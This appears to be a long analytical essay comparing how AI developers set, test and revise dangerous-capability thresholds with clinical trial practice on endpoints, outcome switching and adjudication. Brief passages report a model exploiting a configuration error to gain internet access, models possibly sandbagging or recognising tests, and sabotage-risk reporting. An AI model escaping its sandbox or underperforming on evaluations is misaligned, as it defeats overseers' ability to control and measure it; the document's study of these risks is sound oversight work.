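The burden of proof determines how a developer treats a model in the undecided range. The developer could add safeguards only when the evidence rules the model in, or add them unless the evidence rules it out. The table shows how often each policy would lead to safeguards after 30 attempts.

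| Policy | True success rate of 60% | True success rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if ruled in | 18% | 0.1% |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | 99.9% | 82% |

With the same test and cut-off, a model that is truly over the threshold would nearly always get safeguards under the cautious policy but usually not under the other. The cautious policy would also impose safeguards on most models somewhat below the threshold. Drug regulators require a company to show that its drug works. The equivalent for AI is to require a developer to show that its model is below the threshold, much as the EXCEL investigators had to show that stents were non-inferior to surgery.

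These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the attempts are independent. They do not cover the risk that the tasks are a poor proxy or that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

### Biology: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include stronger security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had not found that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule a crossing out. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes Sonnet 4 as noticeably less capable in biology and chemistry than the company's best model at that time.

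The question was still open nine months after the Opus 4 decision, when Anthropic wrote on February 24, 2026, that biology was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high.

Failing an easy test is often good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing one does not show that the model has crossed it. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through making a virus. But a model may answer them all correctly and still be unable to help a novice whose cell cultures keep dying.

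Anthropic's precaution protected the public, but it did less to persuade others. The company had expected a crossing to help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it conceded that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable but warned that stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A company that would have to adopt those safeguards has more reason to demand proof of a crossing before it acts.

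### The wet-lab trial

The best way to find out whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is to test them there. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest randomised trial of this kind. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work.

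The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, their tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

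The primary endpoint required success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Accurate and consistent dilutions | Higher with AI |
| Cell culture (core) | Cells stayed healthy through three rounds of growth | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without |
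| Molecular cloning (core) | Two DNA molecules with the correct sequence | Lower with AI |
| Virus production (core) | Enough copies of a harmless virus | Higher with AI |
| RNA measurement | An estimate within a factor of two | Higher with AI |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis devised after the results were known, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

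Unlike a composite endpoint, which counts any one of its components, this all-tasks endpoint requires every component, so there are fewer successes to compare. Suppose AI raises success at cell culture from 55% to 69% but has no effect on two other tasks, each of which 25% of people in both groups complete. Suppose also that success at each task is independent of success at the others. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial that measured cell culture alone would need about 185 people per arm. A trial that required all three tasks would need about 7,600 per arm, because it would be comparing success rates of 3.4% and 4.3%. Even if AI raised success at all three tasks by the same proportion, that trial would need about 675 people per arm.

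An all-tasks endpoint can work if the tasks are easier and AI helps with each of them, because the improvements multiply. Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the sequence, a difference that 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters also expected far more success than occurred, at 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

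Using an endpoint that requires success on every task still makes sense, because somebody who can grow cells but can't assemble DNA cannot make a virus. Completing the sequence is therefore a closer measure of the danger than completing any single task. The better design is probably to keep the all-tasks endpoint, plan for low success rates and formally include progress through the steps in the analysis.

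The main result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, or making it much less likely. If "significant" help means at least doubling the chance of success, the trial doesn't show whether AI crossed that threshold. If AI truly made no difference and 6.6% of people completed the sequence, researchers would need roughly 460 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, which is about six times the size of this trial.

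Tests on a computer suggested a much larger benefit from AI than the laboratory results did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Hong and colleagues suggest that the laboratory results were weaker because novices may not notice when an answer is wrong, and in the cloning task the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

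Newer models also came out before the trial was finished and published. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session, so they did most of their work with older models. When the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.6. Six days later, Anthropic, which had advised on the trial's design, complained that an extensive wet-lab trial it had supported had given ambiguous results, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

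This delay matters more for ruling out a crossing than for showing one. If a trial showed that a 2025 model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable successor would probably do so too. A finding that the 2025 model was safe would be much weaker evidence about its successor.

### AI research: when the tests saturate

A test saturates when models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the formula from psychology given earlier, success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. A model with ability four units above a task's difficulty succeeds 98.2% of the time, and one six units above succeeds 99.8% of the time. On a 30-question test at that difficulty, the two models' expected scores differ by less than half a question. On questions hard enough that the weaker model would succeed half the time, the stronger one would succeed 88% of the time.

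Saturation has made it harder for Anthropic to show that its models are below its threshold for automating AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, which was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A crossing would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The uncertainty led Anthropic to do some of that work anyway, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage.

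Later that month, under its new policy, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and said Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. The two statements are compatible, because automating all research is much harder than automating an entry-level job. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating, though the rating could still be correct.

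*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, and that the company rated the risk as low but with less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

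Anthropic also had a newer test, CoBench, in which models must find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Two earlier models had scored 54.8% and 50.3%. The test leaves out problems that one of those models, Mythos Preview, already solved reliably, which keeps the test from saturating but makes that model look weaker by comparison. The 85% mark is a judgement, since diagnosing past problems is only part of a researcher's job.

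The threshold's other condition is a doubling of progress plausibly caused by automation. To assess it, Anthropic looked at an index of model capabilities over time. Its Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend, but the company believed that AI assistance had not caused the jump. Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning, well short of the explosive progress it fears most, so the threshold has its own safety margin.

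OpenAI found Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Astra scored 78.05% (32 bugs), which OpenAI reported was below its cut-off. With so few bugs, however, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Unless the cut-off was above 88%, that test alone could not rule out a true success rate at or above the cut-off.

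### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's decision on Astra's cybersecurity capability is the clearest case of a model moving from the undecided range to a crossing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and evaluations from the previous few days.

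Without waiting for proof that the model had reached Critical, OpenAI began to isolate test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and monitor its reasoning and actions for dangerous behaviour. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Much of the burden of proof was therefore on showing that the model was below Critical.

On September 1, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The evidence in that announcement and in the system card, published two days afterwards, was of several kinds:

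- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the result was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received but remembered a different one and used that.
- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
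- **Hardened targets.** Experts set Astra to attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. It broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The operating system took it less than 12 hours.
- **Outside tests.** Irregular, the security lab that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February.

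The attacks on hardened targets are the strongest part of this evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, while even many failures leave some doubt about whether it can. The attacks also avoid most of the problems with proxies, because the targets were real products with real defences.

Irregular's results include some evidence against a crossing. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the lab's seven hardest challenges. But zero successes in seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, by the same calculation as for the 30 failures, so this does little to undermine OpenAI's own demonstrations.

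The evidence has a larger gap on the zero-day condition, which requires attacks on "many" systems that are also "hardened". OpenAI's experts reported success against only two hardened targets. Irregular's 86 solved challenges cover a much wider range of targets, including browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none of those targets was fully hardened. OpenAI had to infer from both sets of results that the model could break into many hardened systems. The inference is reasonable, but nobody had tested it directly.

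## Revising a threshold and gaming its components

Clear wording and careful testing achieve little if a company can change the threshold after seeing the results. Clinical trial researchers call the equivalent practice "outcome switching", or reporting different outcomes from the ones they planned to measure. AI developers often revise their thresholds, sometimes for good reasons, so outsiders need a way to tell whether a revision improves the threshold or merely suits the developer.

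### Four ways to game a composite endpoint

Trialists can game a composite endpoint by adding a common but mild event. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients in each arm die or have a heart attack, so the drug does nothing to prevent serious events. Another 140 patients on placebo and 90 on the drug make a short hospital visit for chest pain. If the trialists add those visits to the composite, the event rate is 20% on placebo and 15% on the drug, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (P ≈ 0.003).

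Another way to game a composite endpoint is to drop an awkward component. Suppose a different trial has 2,000 patients in each arm, and no patient has both a heart attack and a stroke.

| Patients affected | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 160 | 120 |
| Stroke | 40 | 70 |
| Either | 200 | 190 |

The composite falls by 5%, which could easily be due to chance. If the trialists drop strokes from the composite, they can report a statistically significant 25% reduction and leave out 30 extra strokes.

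Trialists can also choose the endpoint after seeing the data. Five possible components can form 31 different endpoints (2<sup>5</sup> − 1). Even if a drug has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent components shows a statistically significant benefit is about 12%, and trying the 26 combinations as well raises it further.

The last way is to keep the endpoint unchanged and emphasise its favourable part. Cordoba and colleagues criticised abstracts that did this by implying a benefit on the most important component.

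An AI developer usually hopes its model is below a threshold, so it would game the components in the opposite direction. It could add a condition the model doesn't meet, remove an alternative the model does meet, replace a test after seeing the score, or emphasise the tests the model failed.

### The COMPare project

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) measured how often leading journals published trials with switched outcomes. They examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They compared the outcomes in each published report with those in the trial's protocol or public registry entry. When the two differed without explanation, they sent the journal a correction letter and followed what happened for a year.

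| Measure | Average | Range between journals |
|---|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes that trialists reported correctly | 76% | 25% to 96% |
| Planned secondary outcomes that trialists reported correctly | 55% | 31% to 72% |
| Undeclared new outcomes per trial | 5.4 | 2.9 to 8.3 |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 87% | 67% to 100% |
| Letters that the journal published | 40% | 0% to 100% |

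The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* published none. *Annals* published letters, but its editors warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate reflection of a trial's quality. They considered the method too rigid, partly because registry entries can be vague. Some editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this is slow and few readers will do it.

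The 87% figure includes minor discrepancies and doesn't show that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. But the editors' objection about vague registry entries is also a reason to write better ones. Only 29 of the trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders had little besides the registry entries to check the others against.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a trial-reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change. COMPare therefore objected to undeclared changes, and a few sentences in the original articles could have prevented most of the letters.

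### When a change is legitimate

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally required trialists to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient. The entry names the primary outcome, and registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see what changed and when.

The timing matters because of blinding. Suppose trialists expect 10% of patients to have an event, but halfway through the trial they see that only 5% have, counting both arms together. They add hospital admission for heart failure to the endpoint so that the trial will have enough events. If they don't know which patients got the drug, they can't know whether the new component favours it, so the change is legitimate even though they have seen some data. After unblinding, the same change would be suspect however good the reason, because the results might have influenced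 it. The 2022 paper on blinded selection of composite endpoints describes trials that plan such a choice from the start.

An AI developer has no blinded phase, because it tests models throughout training and knows how the previous model scored before the next one exists. The nearest equivalent would be to apply a new threshold only to models that the developer has not begun to test, and to keep judging current models by the old one. Where that is impractical, the developer can report its finding under both thresholds.

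### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.1 of its policy covered AI systems able to "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The new text covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. It appears unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

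The change from helping to substituting drew the most attention, but Anthropic altered other parts of the threshold too.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, such as a few hundred people |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
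| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Some of these changes make the threshold harder to cross and others make it easier. A model that halved the time a team needed would help significantly and so meet the old wording, but it would not meet the new wording if the team still had to recruit one of the rare specialists. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the new wording but not the old.

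Anthropic explained the revision in one clause, saying it would "better track the threat model of concern". That reason is defensible. "Significantly help" is vague, as discussed earlier, while the new version at least specifies a kind of expert, a kind of team and a baseline. If scarce expertise is the main barrier, a threshold about expertise is closer to the danger than one about help in general.

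The new wording soon affected what Anthropic reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August risk report, which covered the period to July 15, found that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The article listed the change among thresholds that had "moved" and said that Anthropic had loosened biology safeguards on a public model in 2026.

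Critics object because "may provide significant uplift" is very close to the old threshold, so a model that might have crossed that threshold in April was clearly below its replacement in August. But the report's finding does not establish that the models had crossed the old threshold, because "may" puts them in the undecided range and the old wording also required possible harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The sequence of events is not evidence of motive either, since a company that had simply found a better description of the danger could have done the same things in the same order.

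The revision may have little practical effect on Anthropic's own safeguards. In both versions, the company plans to respond to a crossing with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. Both versions also recommend that the industry as a whole adopt much stronger security, roughly at RAND's level 4. The revision therefore mainly affects whether governments and other companies hear that a model has crossed a threshold for novel weapons.

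### A change with a fuller explanation

Anthropic explained its July revision of the threshold for automated AI research much more fully. The April text, which clarified what "double" meant, compared the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If a chip shortage would have halved the normal pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The April condition for doubling would then be met, even though the field was moving no faster than before.

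Anthropic said in the policy's changelog that it would not count this as a crossing, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI. Anthropic intended the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI that improves AI leads to ever faster progress. The July text therefore added the second baseline described earlier, the fastest sustained pace without acceleration from AI. In the chip-shortage example, the pace would have to double again to cross the threshold.

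This revision makes the threshold harder to cross, and some readers will disagree with it. If AI is already doing half the work of keeping progress at its normal pace during a chip shortage, progress could jump when the shortage ends, and a company might want its safeguards ready before then. But readers can debate the change because Anthropic described the case that prompted it and how it would decide that case. The one-clause reason for the May revision gives readers much less to evaluate.

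Anthropic admitted that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording was its third in 134 days.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed the category that tracked whether its models could become dangerously persuasive. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved that risk to other policies, including the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

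At the same time, OpenAI adopted five criteria, all of which a capability must meet to be tracked. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement did not specify which criteria persuasion failed to meet.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. Measurability is the most questionable of the five requirements. A company can't apply a threshold it has no way to test, but poor tests don't make a danger smaller. OpenAI partly addressed this with a separate list of capabilities it is still researching, but it left persuasion off that list too.

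A related risk has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, alongside tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's main policy, so a reader who checked only that document would conclude that OpenAI had no tier for harmful manipulation.

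### When a rival releases a dangerous model

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first make sure that the risks really have changed, and must tell the public that it is adjusting its requirements. It must also judge that the change adds no meaningful risk of severe harm overall, and its safeguards must stay "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

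The clause is better than an unannounced exception because OpenAI stated these conditions in advance. It resembles a trial protocol that specifies when researchers may change the endpoint. The argument for the clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model will prevent less harm if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model.

The weak point is the condition about overall risk. Several companies could each judge in turn that their own release adds little risk, which would produce the "risk creep" described earlier. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one would set the level the rest had to stay above.

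Anthropic's policy also has commitments that depend on competitors, but these are designed to tighten its safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these commitments apply. In the terms of the last section, it has to rule the scenario in before either commitment takes effect, so it can use its judgement when the evidence is unclear.

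### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI announced another revision of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, covers training as well as deployment, and better reflects what future models can do and where they operate.

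When OpenAI released the 2025 version of its framework, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, the company had a model that might have such capabilities and was working out many of the safeguards as it went.

OpenAI has apparently not published the new framework. The company rated Astra under the existing one in September, and two further publications followed in November:

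- **November 17.** OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the three tracked categories from 2025. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement.
- **November 18.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards during research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that models must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

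The November 17 ratings are some evidence against the suspicion that companies revise thresholds to avoid crossing them. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, and the company reported that rating under the threshold's old wording while it was revising that wording. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the rating "rather than dodging", though he doubted that the accompanying safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

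However, OpenAI is now in the position of a trialist who has seen the results. It knows how Astra performs on the tests for each category, so the people who write any new definition of Critical will know whether Astra meets it. If OpenAI waited until it had no such knowledge, it would never revise the framework. It can, however, publish Astra's rating under the new definition next to its existing rating.

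### Weak elicitation

A developer can also change a finding without touching the threshold, by putting less effort into elicitation. In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced its first framework, it published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of the old one. Besides the missing safety buffer described earlier, the list included these lapses:

- Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which it said gave its teams time to improve their elicitation.
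- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to update the text too.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers get the model to reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which they take several attempts and keep the best.

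The last of these matters most because the techniques can have a large effect. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked will care about the 89%. A tester who makes one attempt per task will report 20%, and could rate the model well below a threshold that it would exceed when an attacker used it. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

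Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could not have compiled it. But outsiders could recognise lapses such as the late evaluations only because the first framework was specific. The October 2024 version doubled the interval between evaluations to six months. It also replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort attackers would likely make. The new requirement is closer to what matters, but it is harder to show that the company has broken it.

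In the same version, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The saturated tests for AI research show that these problems are real. A trialist would still worry, because a company that chooses its tests after seeing some of the scores can choose the ones that support its case. A compromise would be to register the tests for each model shortly before running them and to report every registered test, including those the company later decided were poor.

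Better elicitation may not be enough in every case, since models may recognise that they are being tested or deliberately underperform.

### Binding commitments or flexible ones

The argument for making a threshold binding is that it is meant to settle a company's response in advance. If the company can rewrite the threshold under commercial pressure, when a finished model is waiting for release, the commitment does not change what the company does. Others also rely on the commitment. A government may hold back from regulating because companies have promised to stop at a certain point, and a rival may accept a delay because it expects the others to do the same.

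Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued for a more flexible approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them as they learned from using them, with firmer, enforceable rules to follow as the field matured. He expected the first commitments to contain mistakes because the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young, but he thought AI was moving too fast for companies to wait until they could write good ones. A company that expects its first commitments to be permanent has a reason to make them weak or to make none at all.

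Anthropic's history offers some support for this. Its first framework called for stronger safeguards if a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. If that judgement was right, a binding version of the original threshold would have forced Anthropic to spend effort on the wrong danger.

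Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed more than a threshold. The earlier policy had committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

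That argument differs from Karnofsky's point about learning. Uncertainty about where the danger lies is a reason to revise a threshold in either direction when the evidence changes, whereas competition is a reason not to act alone even when a company is sure that the danger is real. Better tests will reduce the uncertainty but not the competition. The remedy for competition is a rule that binds several developers at once. Anthropic accepts this and favours third-party oversight of all relevant developers. OpenAI reached a similar position in its November proposal for shared standards. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it left open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass.

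Companies are still learning how to evaluate models, which is a strong reason to keep the content of a threshold open to revision but a much weaker reason to avoid committing to a procedure for revising it. Even without a mature science of evaluation, a company could firmly commit to publishing every revision with its reasons and reporting what the old wording would have implied, while remaining free to change the thresholds themselves.

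### What a revision should come with

Dated versions are the minimum. When EXCEL's leaders were accused of changing the definition, they could respond by pointing to the first and last protocols. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, recording the differences and keeping the current version online. A stronger rule would require publication some weeks earlier, so that readers could find problems such as the ambiguity over "double" before the new version applied to any model.

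Marked-up copies save readers from comparing long documents line by line, as COMPare had to do for journals. By May 2026, Anthropic had published them for four of its seven revisions. The exceptions were the two large rewrites and version 2.1, which added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. After a full rewrite, a marked-up copy is of little use, and a table showing each old threshold beside its replacement, or stating that there is none, would be more helpful. Such a table would have made the removal of persuasion hard to miss.

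When a developer revises a threshold, its explanation should include a case that meets one wording but not the other, as Anthropic's explanation of its July change did. "Better tracks the threat model" could describe almost any revision. If Anthropic had described a model that would significantly help a team without replacing a specialist, and explained why it should not count as crossing the threshold, readers could have judged the May change on its merits.

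Reporting findings under both wordings is the most useful of these safeguards and the least common. In at least the first report after a change, the company would state whether each current model crosses the old threshold, the new one, both or neither. For novel weapons in August 2026, Anthropic might have reported "cannot rule out" under the old wording and "not crossed" under the new. Readers would then have known that the change in wording affected the result, and Anthropic could have defended the change directly.

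This would take some extra work, and a company may object to having to keep applying a definition it considers wrong. But it will usually have the evidence already, and a short finding that states the uncertainty would be enough. Anthropic has revisited a published judgement before. In its August report, it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" because, The Next Web reports, it had overlooked the platforms where contractors used models without the usual biology filters in its February report.

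## How trials adjudicate events, and whether it changes results

An AI company usually writes its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. In many large trials, a clinical events committee makes the corresponding decision. This panel of specialists adjudicates events, judging under written rules whether each one meets its definition. Trialists have compared results with and without these committees to find out whether adjudication makes a difference.

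### How a committee judges a case

The committee works from a charter. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a charter should contain, based on a meeting that the FDA co-sponsored. The charter defines each event exactly and specifies how staff will look for possible events, what goes into each case file, which missing documents make a case impossible to judge, and how members vote.

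Suppose a patient goes to hospital with chest pain, and the local doctor reports a heart attack. The case then goes through these steps:

1. **Case file.** An office collects the hospital notes, ECGs, blood results and scans, and checks that nothing is missing, as Held (2018), in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, describes. Staff remove anything that would show which treatment the patient received. This is most important in open-label trials, where patients and doctors know the treatment. The protocol of one such trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, requires staff to redact records before reviewers see them.
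2. **Two reviews.** Two specialists read the file and decide separately. Seltzer and colleagues prefer this to a group discussion, which a dominant personality can sway.
3. **Tie-break.** If the reviewers disagree, the next step depends on the charter. In the trial described in *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, one reviewer explains the decision to the other. If they still disagree, a third, who doesn't know their answers, makes the final decision. Other trials send the case to the full committee.
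4. **Quality checks.** The organisers track how often reviewers disagree with each other and with the local doctors. A speaker at a workshop run by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, summarised in DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), recommended setting targets for both rates. FDA staff there wanted to help develop standard targets.

A third reviewer helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) considers reviewers who each mistake 10% of non-events for events. If their errors are independent, a majority of three makes that mistake 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, three reviewers are no better than one. Three identical tests of an AI model would likewise be no better than one.

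### Keeping the committee separate

*Independence of clinical events committees* (Spitzer, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2022) defines an independent adjudicator as someone with no other role in the trial. Adjudicators should also have no conflict of interest with the sponsor, the participating hospitals, the statisticians or the regulator. The sponsor may have a say in the definitions and procedures, but Seltzer and colleagues want the reviewers and the organisation that runs the committee to be completely independent of the sponsor once the charter is signed and reviews begin.

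Committee members should also not serve on the data monitoring committee, which examines results by treatment arm during the trial and can recommend stopping it early. Someone on both committees could know which treatment was doing better while deciding whether an unclear case was a heart attack.

Much of this advice comes from people who are paid to run adjudication. Seltzer, for example, was an employee and shareholder of a company that specialises in it. That is a reason to look for independent evidence on whether committees are worthwhile, though the rules about separation are sensible either way.

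### Finding the events

In a common arrangement, local doctors decide whether an event occurred and send the adjudication committee only the cases they consider events. The committee can reject false reports but cannot recover events the doctors missed. If the doctors miss 15% of true events and the committee wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, the trial loses about 19% of true events.

Kahan and colleagues point out that this arrangement is contradictory because it relies on local doctors to recognise non-events but not events. They recommend sending the committee every case except those that are definitely not events. Seltzer and colleagues suggest that staff also search the trial's records for warning signs, such as certain symptoms, prescriptions or blood results, whether or not the local doctor suspected an event.

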